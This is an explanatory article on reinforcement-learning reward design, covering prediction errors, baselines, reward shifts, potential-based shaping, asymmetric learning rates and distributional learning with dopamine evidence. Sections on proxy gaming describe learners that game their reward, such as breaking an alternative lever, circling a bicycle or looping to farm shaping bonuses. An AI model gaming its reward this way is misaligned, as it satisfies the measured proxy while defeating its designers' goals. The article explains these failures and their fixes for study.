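# Reward signals that combine positive, negative and counterfactual outcomes in reinforcement learning

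## Rewards, prediction errors and foregone outcomes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the "learner" or "agent", improves its behaviour by trial and error, without being shown the correct action. After each action it receives a reward, a number that may be positive, zero or negative, and it adjusts its behaviour to accumulate as much reward as possible. Psychologists and neuroscientists use much the same mathematics to describe how animals and people learn from food, money, shocks and losses.

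A single reward number for each action leaves out a lot of information. An animal that finds less food than usual has gained something but still has reason to look elsewhere. A gambler who wins a small sum may also learn that another bet would have won a large one. Engineers and neuroscientists have therefore studied signals that also include losses, harms, and the outcomes of actions the learner did not take. These signals all build on the same few standard methods.

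### The learning loop

At each step the learner observes a state s, such as its location or what it sees, and chooses an action a. The environment then returns a reward r and a new state s′. The learner chooses actions using a rule called the policy, π. Policies are often random, so π(a|s) denotes the probability of choosing action a in state s. The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which assumes that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

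The learner does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1, and at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. The value of a state, V(s), is the learner's expected return if it starts in s and follows its policy. The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return if the learner starts in s, takes action a first and then follows the policy.

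The composition of the reward r matters because r has to encode everything the learner is meant to achieve. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, quotes the "reward hypothesis", which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward, and adds that its truth depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

### Updating a value: the temporal-difference error

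A learner faces two levers. It expects a reward of 5, meaning only that its stored value for this situation is 5. It pulls the left lever, receives 3, and the episode ends. The right lever would have given 8.

The most common way to revise a stored value is temporal-difference learning. The learner computes an error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

and moves its estimate a small fraction η, the learning rate, in the direction of that error:

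V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ.

Nothing follows the pull, so V(s′) is 0 and δ = 3 + 0 − 5 = −2. With η = 0.1, the estimate drops from 5 to 4.8. If the learner keeps pulling the left lever and the reward stays at 3, the next errors are −1.8 and −1.62, and the errors keep shrinking until the estimate settles at 3. After that, a reward of 3 produces no error because the learner expects it.

The middle term matters when the action leads to a state that has value. Suppose the same pull paid 3 and also led to a state worth 4. With γ = 0.9, the error would be 3 + 3.6 − 5 = +1.6, even though the reward was lower than expected. The full definition of a prediction error is therefore the outcome received, plus the value now expected, minus the value expected before. *An efficiency framework for valence processing systems inspired by soft cross-wiring* (Montague, Kishida and colleagues, 2016) points to substantial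 evidence that some dopamine neurons in the mammalian midbrain signal an error of this form.

State values alone do not tell a learner which action to take, so Q-learning, a widely used variant of temporal-difference learning, estimates the value of each action in each state. It computes the error as r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a), where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) notes that estimates stored in a table converge, under certain assumptions, to the values of the best possible policy. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network trained to reduce the squared error.

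### Updating a policy: baseline and advantage

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Write θ for the policy's adjustable parameters. After an action, the update is

θ ← θ + η (G − b(s)) ∇ log π(a|s).

The last factor is the direction in which θ must move to make the chosen action more probable. The bracket decides how far to go, and whether to go that way or the opposite way. The term b(s) is the baseline, a reference level that the learner subtracts before updating. (In the complete algorithm, known as REINFORCE, the update sums over all steps of an episode and discounts the later ones.)

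The lever example shows what the baseline does. Let θ be the log-odds of pulling left, and suppose the learner currently pulls each lever half the time. The last factor is then +0.5 after a left pull and −0.5 after a right pull. Without a baseline, a left pull with reward 3 changes θ in proportion to +1.5, and a right pull with reward 8 changes it in proportion to −4. The average is −1.25, so over many pulls the learner moves towards the better lever, but every left pull moves it towards the worse one because the reward is positive. With a baseline of 5 subtracted from each reward, the left pull contributes (3 − 5) × 0.5 = −1 and the right pull contributes (8 − 5) × −0.5 = −1.5. The average is still −1.25, but both pulls now move the learner towards the better lever, and their contributions differ by 0.5 instead of 5.5.

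The average would stay the same with other figures too, because the probabilities of all actions sum to one. When one action gains probability, the others lose the same amount in total, so a baseline that multiplies all of these changes equally cancels out. This holds as long as the baseline doesn't depend on which action the learner took. Such a baseline changes the noise in learning but not its direction. A common choice is the state's value, V(s). In language-model training, it is often the average reward of a group of answers to the same question.

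With V(s) as the baseline, the quantity in the bracket estimates the advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes the advantage as a measure of how much better an action is than following the policy. Murphy shows that the temporal-difference error is a one-sample estimate of the advantage. "Actor-critic" methods use this error in both update rules, so the same −2 lowers the value estimate and makes a left pull less likely. However, any mistake in V(s′) biases the one-step error. The full return avoids this bias because it does not rely on V(s′), but it is noisier. Many algorithms use a weighted mixture of the two.

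### What "negative" can mean

People who write about learning from "negative" signals may mean any of several different quantities, which causes much confusion.

An aversive outcome, such as a shock, a collision or a loss of money, is bad in itself. A negative prediction error means that the outcome was worse than the learner expected, whether or not it was bad in itself. A negative advantage means that an action does worse than the policy's average in that state. In the lever example, the outcome is a gain of 3, the prediction error is −2, and the shortfall against the foregone outcome (what the other lever would have brought) is 5. These numbers can vary independently.

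| Expected | Received | Other lever would have paid | Outcome | Prediction error | Shortfall (other lever minus received) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 8 | gain | −2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | gain | 0 | 5 |
| −5 | −3 | −8 | loss | +2 | −5 |

In the last row, the learner loses 3, had expected to lose 5, and would have lost 8 with the other lever. The outcome is aversive but better than the learner expected.

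What a prediction error's sign means also depends on how outcomes are coded. Montague and colleagues define one value function for rewards and a parallel one for aversive events that treats harm as a positive quantity to predict. In the second function, a positive error means more harm than predicted, and a negative error means less harm than predicted, or relief.

Prediction error and advantage are harder to distinguish, because the prediction error in a single trial serves as an estimate of the advantage. The prediction error includes chance variation in the reward, while the advantage averages over it. Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 3 on half of its pulls and 9 on the rest, so that it averages 6, while the value of the state is 5. A pull that yields 3 produces a prediction error of −2, but the lever's advantage is +1, so a learner would be wrong to abandon the lever after that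 one pull. The same caution applies to the foregone 8, which may also have been high by chance.

Unlike rewards, advantages also average to zero in every state when weighted by the policy's probabilities. If the actions the policy uses in a state differ in value, some must have negative advantages and others positive ones, even if every outcome is a gain or every outcome is a loss. A negative advantage therefore does not show that anything harmful happened.

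The counterfactual prediction error is the difference between the outcome a learner obtained and one it could have obtained. Its sign depends on the order of subtraction, which varies between authors. Montague and colleagues discuss a game in which a player bets a fraction of their holdings on a price, and they subtract the actual result from the result of betting everything. A player who bets 40% before a 10% rise gains 4% and has an error of +6 percentage points, which is the gain they missed. Before a 10% fall, the same player loses 4% and has an error of −6 points, which reflects the loss they avoided. On this convention, the learner at the levers has an error of 8 − 3 = +5, and with the order reversed the error is −5.

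### Two uses of a foregone outcome

A learner that finds out about the foregone reward of 8 can use it to update its estimate for the right lever, just as if it had pulled that lever. If the stored estimate is 6 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new estimate is 6.2. One pull can then update the estimates for both levers. The learner still seeks the highest return, and it should reach the same conclusions sooner if the report about the other lever is accurate.

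The other use puts the comparison into the reward itself. The designer subtracts the foregone outcome, so the left pull now scores 3 − 8 = −5 and the right pull scores 8 − 3 = +5. The right lever still scores higher, but this reward can favor worse outcomes when the learner can influence which alternatives it faces. Suppose a second room has levers that give 6 and 0. The best pull there scores 6 − 0 = 6, compared with 5 in the first room, so a learner trained on the difference would choose the second room and get 6 when it could have had 8. It could also stay in the first room and break the left lever so that it gives nothing, which would raise its score from 5 to 8 without changing the outcome it receives.

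Whether subtraction causes a problem depends on where it takes place. A baseline is subtracted in the update, after the learner has collected its reward, so it doesn't change the return that the learner maximises. A number subtracted from the reward becomes part of that return. It therefore affects the value of every earlier state, and the learner can make earlier choices that keep the number small.

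Changing a reward can change the agent's goal. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that earns extra reward for contact with the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. He also reports an exception, proved in a 1999 publication. If the added term has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any fixed score for states, then the additions along a whole run sum to a constant. The agent gains Φ when it reaches the ball and loses it when it leaves, so going back and forth earns nothing extra and the best policy stays the best. Subtracting a foregone outcome from the reward does not usually fit this form, so whether it changes the goal depends on the case.

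### Proxies and proxy gaming

A company wants its customers' problems solved but pays its telephone staff by the number of calls they finish per hour. Staff can raise that number by cutting off difficult callers, which leaves those callers' problems unsolved. The number of calls is a proxy, a measured quantity that is rewarded in place of what the designer wants. Proxy gaming, also called reward hacking in the machine-learning literature, means raising the proxy without achieving the goal it stands for, or at the expense of that goal. It requires no ill will or malfunction, since the learner that broke the left lever did what its reward favoured.

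Adding terms to the reward signal could make it harder or easier to game. If a company deducts pay from its phone staff for every customer who has to ring back, they have less reason to hang up on customers. But each added term is also a measurement that can be gamed, and a comparison with an alternative can be gamed either by raising the measured outcome or by lowering the estimate of the alternative.

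Does it matter where zero lies on the reward scale, and does a penalty teach anything that a smaller reward would not? What happens to a learner that gives bad surprises more weight than good ones, or that tracks rewards and punishments separately? Animal and human experiments provide evidence on whether brains do either of these things, and on whether they register what another choice would have brought. For designed systems, including language models trained on both right and wrong answers, the practical questions are when information about losses and alternatives speeds up learning, when it changes the goal, and whether it makes the proxy easier or harder to game.

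## The zero point of reward and what a penalty changes

Adding 10 to every reward turns losses smaller than 10 into gains but leaves the differences between rewards unchanged. This can change the best policy only if the learner's actions affect how long the task lasts.

### When a constant changes nothing

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to each reward adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to the return. At γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward raises the value of every action in every state by 100. A learner chooses between actions by comparing their values, so raising them all by 100 doesn't change which is highest. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, use this argument to show that the best policy stays the same when every reward is shifted by the same constant or multiplied by the same positive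 number.

The same is true when episodes have a fixed length. If every episode lasts 20 steps and there is no discounting, the constant adds 20c to the return whatever the learner does. More generally, a constant is harmless if, from any given state, every possible continuation has the same length (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*).

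In such tasks, a penalty affects the best policy in the same way as a smaller reward. Giving 1 for success and 0 for failure leads to the same best policy as giving 0 for success and −1 for failure.

### When the agent can end the episode

Many tasks stop when the agent reaches a goal or makes a fatal mistake. Murphy's overview treats the end of such an episode as a state that leads only to itself and gives a reward of 0 at every step. Adding a constant to the rewards during the episode leaves those zeros unchanged, so a positive constant makes continuing more attractive relative to stopping, and a negative constant makes it less attractive.

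An agent stands 10 steps from a goal and 2 steps from a cliff. Reaching the goal earns a reward of +3, falling off the cliff gives −4, and both end the episode. The agent also receives a fixed reward for each step it takes, including the last. The first two rows of the table are undiscounted. The third uses γ = 0.99 because the return from wandering forever at +1 per step would be unbounded without discounting.

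| Reward per step | Jump off the cliff | Walk to the goal | Wander forever | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 − 4 = −6 | −10 + 3 = −7 | unlimited loss | cliff |
| 0 | −4 | +3 | 0 | goal |
| +1 (γ = 0.99) | about −2 | about 12.3 | 100 | wander |

With a reward of −1 per step, the eight extra steps to the goal reduce the total reward by 8, but reaching the goal is worth only 7 more than jumping off the cliff, so the agent does best to jump. The two routes tie at −0.875 per step, and any larger penalty makes jumping the better choice. With a reward of +1 per step, the agent has no reason to finish.

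The designer could increase the penalty for falling. At −1 a step, a reward of −6 for the fall would make the return from jumping −8, and the agent would walk to the goal. But the right size for this penalty depends on the layout. If the goal were 20 steps away, walking there would return −17, and the penalty would have to be larger than 15 to deter the agent from jumping.

A constant would be harmless here too if the agent kept receiving it after the episode ended. Designers can get the same effect by adding the remainder to the final reward. If they add 1 to each step at γ = 0.99, they would add 100 to the final step instead, which is the discounted total of the constant from that step onward. This raises the discounted return of every route by exactly 100, whether it ends at the cliff, ends at the goal or never ends.

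The problem is harder to spot when a program learns the reward from human judgements. In a common method, people compare two short clips of behaviour, and their preference is modelled as depending on the difference between the clips' summed rewards. If each clip has five steps, adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds 5c to both sums and leaves the difference unchanged. Knox and colleagues point out that c therefore cannot be learned from such data, yet it can determine whether the agent should finish the task. In their example, a grid world gives a reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches its goal. Changing that reward to +1 makes the best policy avoid the goal. In their grid-world experiments with episodes of varying length, this method performed "catastrophically poorly" without a correction, with both simulated and human preferences.

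*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to extend finished episodes with steps that have a reward of 0. A clip that finishes early then contains fewer ordinary steps than a clip that runs on, so the constant no longer cancels when people compare the two. Knox and colleagues prefer to change the assumption about people, and model them as favouring the clip that departs less from the best possible actions. Because a constant can change which actions are best, it can also change the preferences the model predicts, so the data can rule out wrong constants.

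### Survival bias in imitation learning

A designer can also fix the sign of every reward by accident. Adversarial imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert's demonstrations without a hand-written reward. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action in a given state came from the expert. One popular formula for the agent's reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative. Another is log D, which is never positive. Both rise with D, so a designer could treat them as interchangeable and overlook the difference in sign.

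Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show that they are not. With the positive formula, the agent receives positive reward for every step it stays in the episode, even if the discriminator scores it poorly. Their example has a start state, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. A second route returns from the middle to the start once before continuing to the goal.

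Suppose the discriminator has learned to tell these two routes apart as well as it can. The move from start to middle makes up half the steps on both routes, so D is 1/2 and the reward is about 0.30 (the paper uses base-10 logarithms). The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the looping route's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is about 0.48. The step back never appears in the expert's data, so its reward is roughly 0. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns 0.77 and the looping route returns 1.06, because the looping route receives the reward for the first move twice.

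Kostrikov and colleagues tested the size of this effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose task includes a bonus for surviving. They replaced the discriminator with one that always output 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and no information about the expert. The agent still scored around 1,000 per episode, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on a task like this is therefore weak evidence that an imitation method has learned anything from its demonstrations.

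The negative formula has the opposite bias. Every step is penalised, so the agent gains by ending the episode early, as at the cliff. A related method uses log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative, but this doesn't fully solve the problem either. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the unskilled agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to finish quickly instead of imitating.

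All these formulas set the reward after an episode ends to zero. Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by learning that reward too. They add an input that marks whether the episode is over, and they add steps after the end to both the expert's data and the agent's. The discriminator can then estimate whether the expert would be in the finished state. If it assigns a reward of r_end to each step in that state, the return from the last action is r + γr_end/(1 − γ) instead of r. Kostrikov and colleagues also tried using this sum directly, but training was much less stable than when the agent estimated it step by step.

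They tested the repair on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a chosen block as fast as possible or push one block next to another. People had first demonstrated the tasks in virtual reality. With the always-positive reward and no learned reward for finishing, the agent failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. With the repair, it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

### The circling bicycle

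An agent can also collect reward by going in loops when the designer writes the reward by hand. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent rewarded only on arrival may ride for a very long time before it learns anything, so they also rewarded it for driving towards the goal, but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because on each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading away.

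Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the case to a row of positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives +100, and the designer adds +3 for a move in the right direction. A step forward therefore gives +2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip adds 1 to the total reward. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth forever accumulates more reward than one that reaches the goal.

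If the designer also subtracts 3 for a move in the wrong direction, the step back earns −4 and the round trip totals −2, the same as before the bonus was added. The same holds for the bicycle, because the distance gained towards the goal on any closed path equals the distance lost, so rewards and penalties given at the same rate cancel.

With discounting, the bonus and the penalty don't quite cancel. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 now and a penalty of 1 on the next step leave 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, because the later penalty is discounted. Exact cancellation has to take the discount into account.

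### Potential-based shaping

The added term that stops the soccer-playing agent from profiting by repeated touches of the ball makes this correction exactly. It comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who call the score Φ(s) a potential:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged takes a few lines. For a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of the added terms is

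[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels with the third, and the later terms cancel in the same way. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as the run continues. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The value of each action in a state s therefore drops by the same Φ(s), so the order of the actions stays the same. This holds for every policy, not just the best one, so a policy that was nearly the best before shaping is still nearly the best after it, by the same margin.

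Individual steps can still look profitable. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and an agent sits still 100 metres away. At γ = 0.99 it receives 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = +1 on every step, for a discounted total of 100. But an agent that rides to the goal also collects 100 from the shaping term, so sitting still has no advantage. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against the common claim that a loop earns no shaping reward. It may earn some, but no policy can raise its return by looping.

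Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without the potential form, apart from a rescaling, can make a worse policy come out best in some environment unless the designer knows more about that environment. Penalties for side effects usually lack this form, and designers add them to change the best policy.

If an episode stops after n steps, the leftover γⁿΦ(s_n) no longer vanishes, and it depends on where the agent stopped. In the cliff example with 0 per step and no discounting, suppose the designer gives the cliff a potential of 10 and every other state 0. Jumping then returns −4 + 10 = 6, so the agent prefers it to reaching the goal, which returns 3. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains this failure and the standard fix, from a 2017 paper by Grześ, which sets the potential to 0 in every state that ends an episode. The lump sum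 of 100 on the final step is a special case of this rule, where every ordinary state has a potential of −100 and every final state has 0.

The theorem leaves the choice of potential open. Klassen notes that a potential equal to the true value of each state would make every remaining value zero, so the learner could judge an action by its immediate reward alone. Nobody knows those values in advance, but a rough estimate may be enough. Ng's team tested the idea on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An agent heading for the goal makes about 0.8 steps of progress per move, so they set the potential to minus the grid distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and also tried half that amount.

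The potential can change during training, for instance as the agent's estimates improve. Bahrpeyma reviews a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the terms in the sum still cancel if the designer scores each state with the potential it had when the agent was there. Many deep learning systems store old experience and reuse it. If such a system updates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old potential of the state it left, the terms stop cancelling and the guarantee no longer applies.

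### How a shift affects exploration

Potential-based shaping can change how an agent learns even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping that starts with the potentials as its value estimates. Bahrpeyma explains that the two learners' estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. The learners therefore behave identically if they pick the action with the highest estimate, with or without occasional random choices. The proof covers values stored in a table and doesn't automatically extend to neural networks.

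A constant shift works in much the same way. Suppose a learner faces the two levers that pay 3 and 8, starts with an estimate of 0 for each, always pulls the lever with the higher estimate, and has a learning rate of 0.1. If it first pulls the left lever, which pays 3, that estimate rises to 0.3 while the right lever's stays at 0, so it pulls left forever. If 10 is subtracted from both payments, the first left pull brings −7 and lowers the left estimate to −0.7. The learner then tries the right lever, whose estimate is still 0. The right estimate can never fall below −2, while each further left pull moves the left estimate closer to −7, so the learner eventually pulls only the right lever.

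Subtracting a constant from the reward thus makes untried actions look attractive, and adding a constant makes them look poor. Sun and colleagues argue that the same holds for neural networks whose initial value estimates are near zero, and they tested both subtraction and addition.

To encourage exploration, they shifted rewards down by a constant. In a maze that gave a reward of +1 only at the far corner, Q-learning with a negative shift learned faster than with a standard bonus for rarely visited states. This advantage appeared only in mazes of size 15 and 20, where exploration was hard. In mazes of size 2, 5 and 10, all methods did about equally well. In five further tasks with rare rewards, a shift of −0.5 improved a standard deep Q-learning agent. Shifts between −1 and −2.5 helped a version with a curiosity bonus, but very large shifts made the agent explore so much that it learned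 more slowly.

The curiosity bonus is a positive reward that starts high everywhere and fades as situations become familiar. Adding the bonus in its usual form to deep Q-learning made exploration worse than using no bonus. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the zero point, because a bonus that is positive everywhere acts like an upward shift in reward and makes untried actions look poor. When they subtracted a constant so that the bonus was never above zero, the agent explored far better.

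An upward shift is useful when exploration is impossible. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot check its guesses, so overrating an action that the record doesn't contain can hurt its performance. With 10,000 recorded steps per task, adding a positive constant to the reward improved two established algorithms, and adding a negative one made them worse. Adding 8 worked well in most tasks, but the best constant was 1 in one task and 50 in another.

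The rewards a designer assigns to success and failure have the same effect. In two simulated robot-arm tasks, the usual rewards are 0 for reaching the target and −1 otherwise. Changing them to +1 and 0 slowed learning drastically, though these experiments had only four runs each. Engineers who train language models make a similar choice when they score a wrong answer as 0 or −1.

The largest gain that Sun and colleagues report is on Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, where good agents receive about 5 per step. Subtracting 5 from every reward raised final performance by 60%, while adding 5 slowed learning and lowered the final score. The cause is less clear than in the lever example, because the standard version of this task ends the episode when the figure falls, and the proof that a shift is harmless assumes that the episode never ends. Subtracting 5 per step also removes most of the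 reward for staying upright, so the shift may have changed the agent's goal as well as its exploration. The evidence is clearer for a simulated running robot with fixed-length episodes and rare rewards, where a shift of −0.5 sped up learning and a shift of +0.5 slowed it. There is no theory yet for choosing the constant.

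## Unequal weights for good and bad surprises

Adding a constant to every reward treats good and bad outcomes alike. A learner can also treat them differently, by moving its estimate further after a good surprise than after a bad one, or the other way round. For this it needs two learning rates, η₊ for positive prediction errors and η₋ for negative ones:

V ← V + η₊δ if δ ≥ 0,

V ← V + η₋δ if δ < 0.

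*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) credits this rule to Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) and applies it to a task with three options.

### Where the estimate settles

Suppose a lever gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal chance, and the learner has η₊ = 0.3, η₋ = 0.1 and a current estimate of 5. A win raises the estimate by 1.5 and a loss lowers it by 0.5, so the estimate drifts upwards. As it rises, wins become smaller surprises and losses become larger ones. At 7.5, a win adds 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 and a loss removes 0.1 × 7.5 = 0.75, so the drift stops, though the estimate still fluctuates around 7.5 from pull to pull.

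In general, the average change is zero when ½η₊(10 − V) = ½η₋V, which gives

V = 10 × η₊/(η₊ + η₋).

With equal learning rates, the estimate settles at 5, the true average. If the negative rate is three times the positive one, it settles at 2.5. Only the ratio of the rates determines this level, and more practice does not bring the estimate closer to the average.

A lever that always pays 5 has an estimate of 5 under any pair of rates, because that is the only value at which the error disappears. Unequal rates therefore distort only the estimates of uncertain outcomes. If the lever pays 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the estimate settles at

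V = 10 × η₊p/(η₊p + η₋(1 − p)).

The fraction replaces the true probability. With a positive rate three times the negative one, a 10% chance counts as 25%, a 50% chance as 75% and a 90% chance as about 96%.

### Risk-seeking and risk-averse learners

A learner that values the uncertain lever at 7.5 is risk-seeking, because it will prefer the lever to a certain payment of 7 even though the lever pays only 5 on average. One that values the lever at 2.5 is risk-averse, because it will take a certain payment of 3 instead.

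Engineers could also make a controller cautious by planning for the worst possible outcome, which is often too restrictive, or by passing the total return through an exponential function, which gives no obvious way to learn without a model of the environment. Unequal learning rates need only a small change to ordinary temporal-difference learning. Worst-case planning is a limiting case of this method, because the estimate approaches the lowest possible reward as η₊ shrinks towards zero.

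The two-rate rule multiplies each error by one of two constants, but a learner can pass errors through a curve instead. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) shows that this effectively transforms both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. With a suitable curve, the learner reproduces patterns from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account of how people choose under risk. For instance, people often overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. A constant ratio between the two rates cannot produce this pattern because it shifts all probabilities in the same direction. But if a learner squares each error and keeps its sign, a 10% chance of reward counts as 25% and a 90% chance as 75%.

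*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment in which this kind of model fitted people's choices significantly better than ordinary Q-learning. The model's value estimates also correlated with brain activity in the striatum, cingulate cortex and insula, while standard Q-values did not.

*Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* describes a 2012 experiment by Niv and colleagues in which participants with a higher learning rate for negative than for positive prediction errors tended to avoid risk, and those with the opposite pattern tended to seek it. It also notes disagreement about which pattern is more common. Several recent studies found that people and some animals give more weight to positive errors, but other research suggests that people learn faster from negative experiences and remember them longer. Some of the extra weight on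 positive errors may reflect confirmation bias, which is easier to detect when people also see the outcomes of options they didn't choose.

### When unequal rates help

Unequal rates make an estimate less accurate, but they can still improve choices. Many models of choice use a "softmax" rule, under which the learner picks the option with the higher estimate more often as the gap between the two estimates grows. The table gives that gap for two levers that pay 1 or 0, once the estimates have settled.

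| Chances of payment | Positive rate 3 times larger | Equal rates | Negative rate 3 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% (poor) | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 90% and 80% (rich) | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

In the poor environment, wins are rare and more informative about which lever is better, so a larger positive learning rate widens the gap between the levers' estimated values. In the rich environment, losses are rare, so a larger negative learning rate is better. The benefit is smaller for a learner that always picks the lever with the higher estimate, because random fluctuations in the estimates grow with the gap.

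The best learning rates also depend on whether the environment changes. In simulations reported in *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, agents in a stable environment tended to earn more reward with a low negative rate, while the positive rate mattered less. When the chances of reward changed during the task, raising both rates helped, especially the negative one. After such a change, a previously good option produces a run of bad surprises, and a high negative rate lets the agent abandon it sooner.

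An agent could use several ratios of positive to negative learning rates instead of one. *Opponent Learning with Different Representations in the Cortico-Basal Ganglia Circuits* simulated an agent with two learning systems that represent the environment differently. The agent performed well when the positive rate was four times the negative rate in one system and a quarter of it in the other.

### From several estimates to a distribution

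An ordinary learner assigns the same value to two levers with the same average payout, even if their risks are very different. A set of learners with different ratios of positive to negative rates can distinguish the levers. The table shows the values that five such learners would settle on for four levers that all pay 5 on average. Each column gives the learner's positive rate as a share of its total rate, τ = η₊/(η₊ + η₋).

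| Lever pays | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.75 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 or 6, equal chance | 4.2 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| 0 or 10, equal chance | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 50 with 10% chance, else 0 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 5 | 12.5 | 25 |

The estimates are more spread out when the payments vary more, and those in the last row are lopsided because that lever rarely pays but pays a lot. These estimates are called expectiles, and a complete set of them determines the whole distribution of payments. One can recover this distribution by searching for the one whose expectiles best match the learned values.

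This is one form of distributional reinforcement learning, in which a learner predicts the range of possible returns as well as their average. In another form, each learner moves its estimate by a fixed step, η₊ upwards or η₋ downwards, regardless of the size of the error. The estimate settles where upward and downward steps balance, with a share τ of rewards below it. This value is the τ-quantile, which is the median when τ = 0.5.

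In tasks with several steps, an optimistic learner that always used its own estimate of the next state would add optimism at every step. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, therefore compute each learner's error with next-state values drawn from the whole set of learners.

Dabney and colleagues report that such methods can improve the performance of deep learning systems twofold or more. Their own agent for 57 Atari games had 200 value predictors. They attribute part of the gain to better internal representations. A network that predicts the full range of outcomes must distinguish situations with the same average outcome, which can help even if the agent has no preference about risk.

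### Dopamine neurons with different reversal points

If brains use a similar method, some dopamine neurons should respond to a reward as a good surprise while others respond to the same reward as a bad one. Dabney and colleagues tested this by re-analysing earlier recordings from the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain with many dopamine neurons. In one task, six mice received one of seven randomly chosen amounts of liquid, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. For each of 40 neurons, the researchers estimated the reversal point, the amount at which the response changes from below the neuron's normal firing rate to above it. Under the standard theory, every neuron should have the same reversal point.

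The reversal points varied widely. After a reward of 5 microlitres, 13 of the 40 neurons fired significantly above their normal rate and 10 fired significantly below it. These differences appear consistent because reversal points estimated from half of the trials predicted those from the other half, with a correlation of 0.58. Responses also varied within the mouse that supplied the most neurons, where 6 of 16 fired above their normal rate and 5 fired below it.

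Five other mice smelled odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward. Of 31 dopamine neurons, 10 were significantly optimistic, meaning that their response to the 50% odour was closer to their response to the 90% odour than to the 10% odour. Another 9 were significantly pessimistic, with a response closer to that for the 10% odour. About 3 neurons would have reached significance by chance.

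Different reversal points could have many causes, but the theory also predicts that a neuron that responds more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones should have a higher reversal point, for the same reason that a learner with a larger positive rate settles above the average. Dabney and colleagues measured the two slopes for each neuron and found this relationship both across all the mice and within the mouse with the most recorded neurons. They then treated each reversal point as an expectile and reconstructed a distribution of rewards that had several peaks, like the one the mice had experienced.

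This evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers recorded most neurons in different sessions, so neurons could have looked different only because the mouse expected more reward on some days than on others. They found no relationship between a neuron's optimism and how much the mice licked in anticipation of reward, which makes this explanation less likely. The comparisons within a single animal also rest mainly on one mouse per task.

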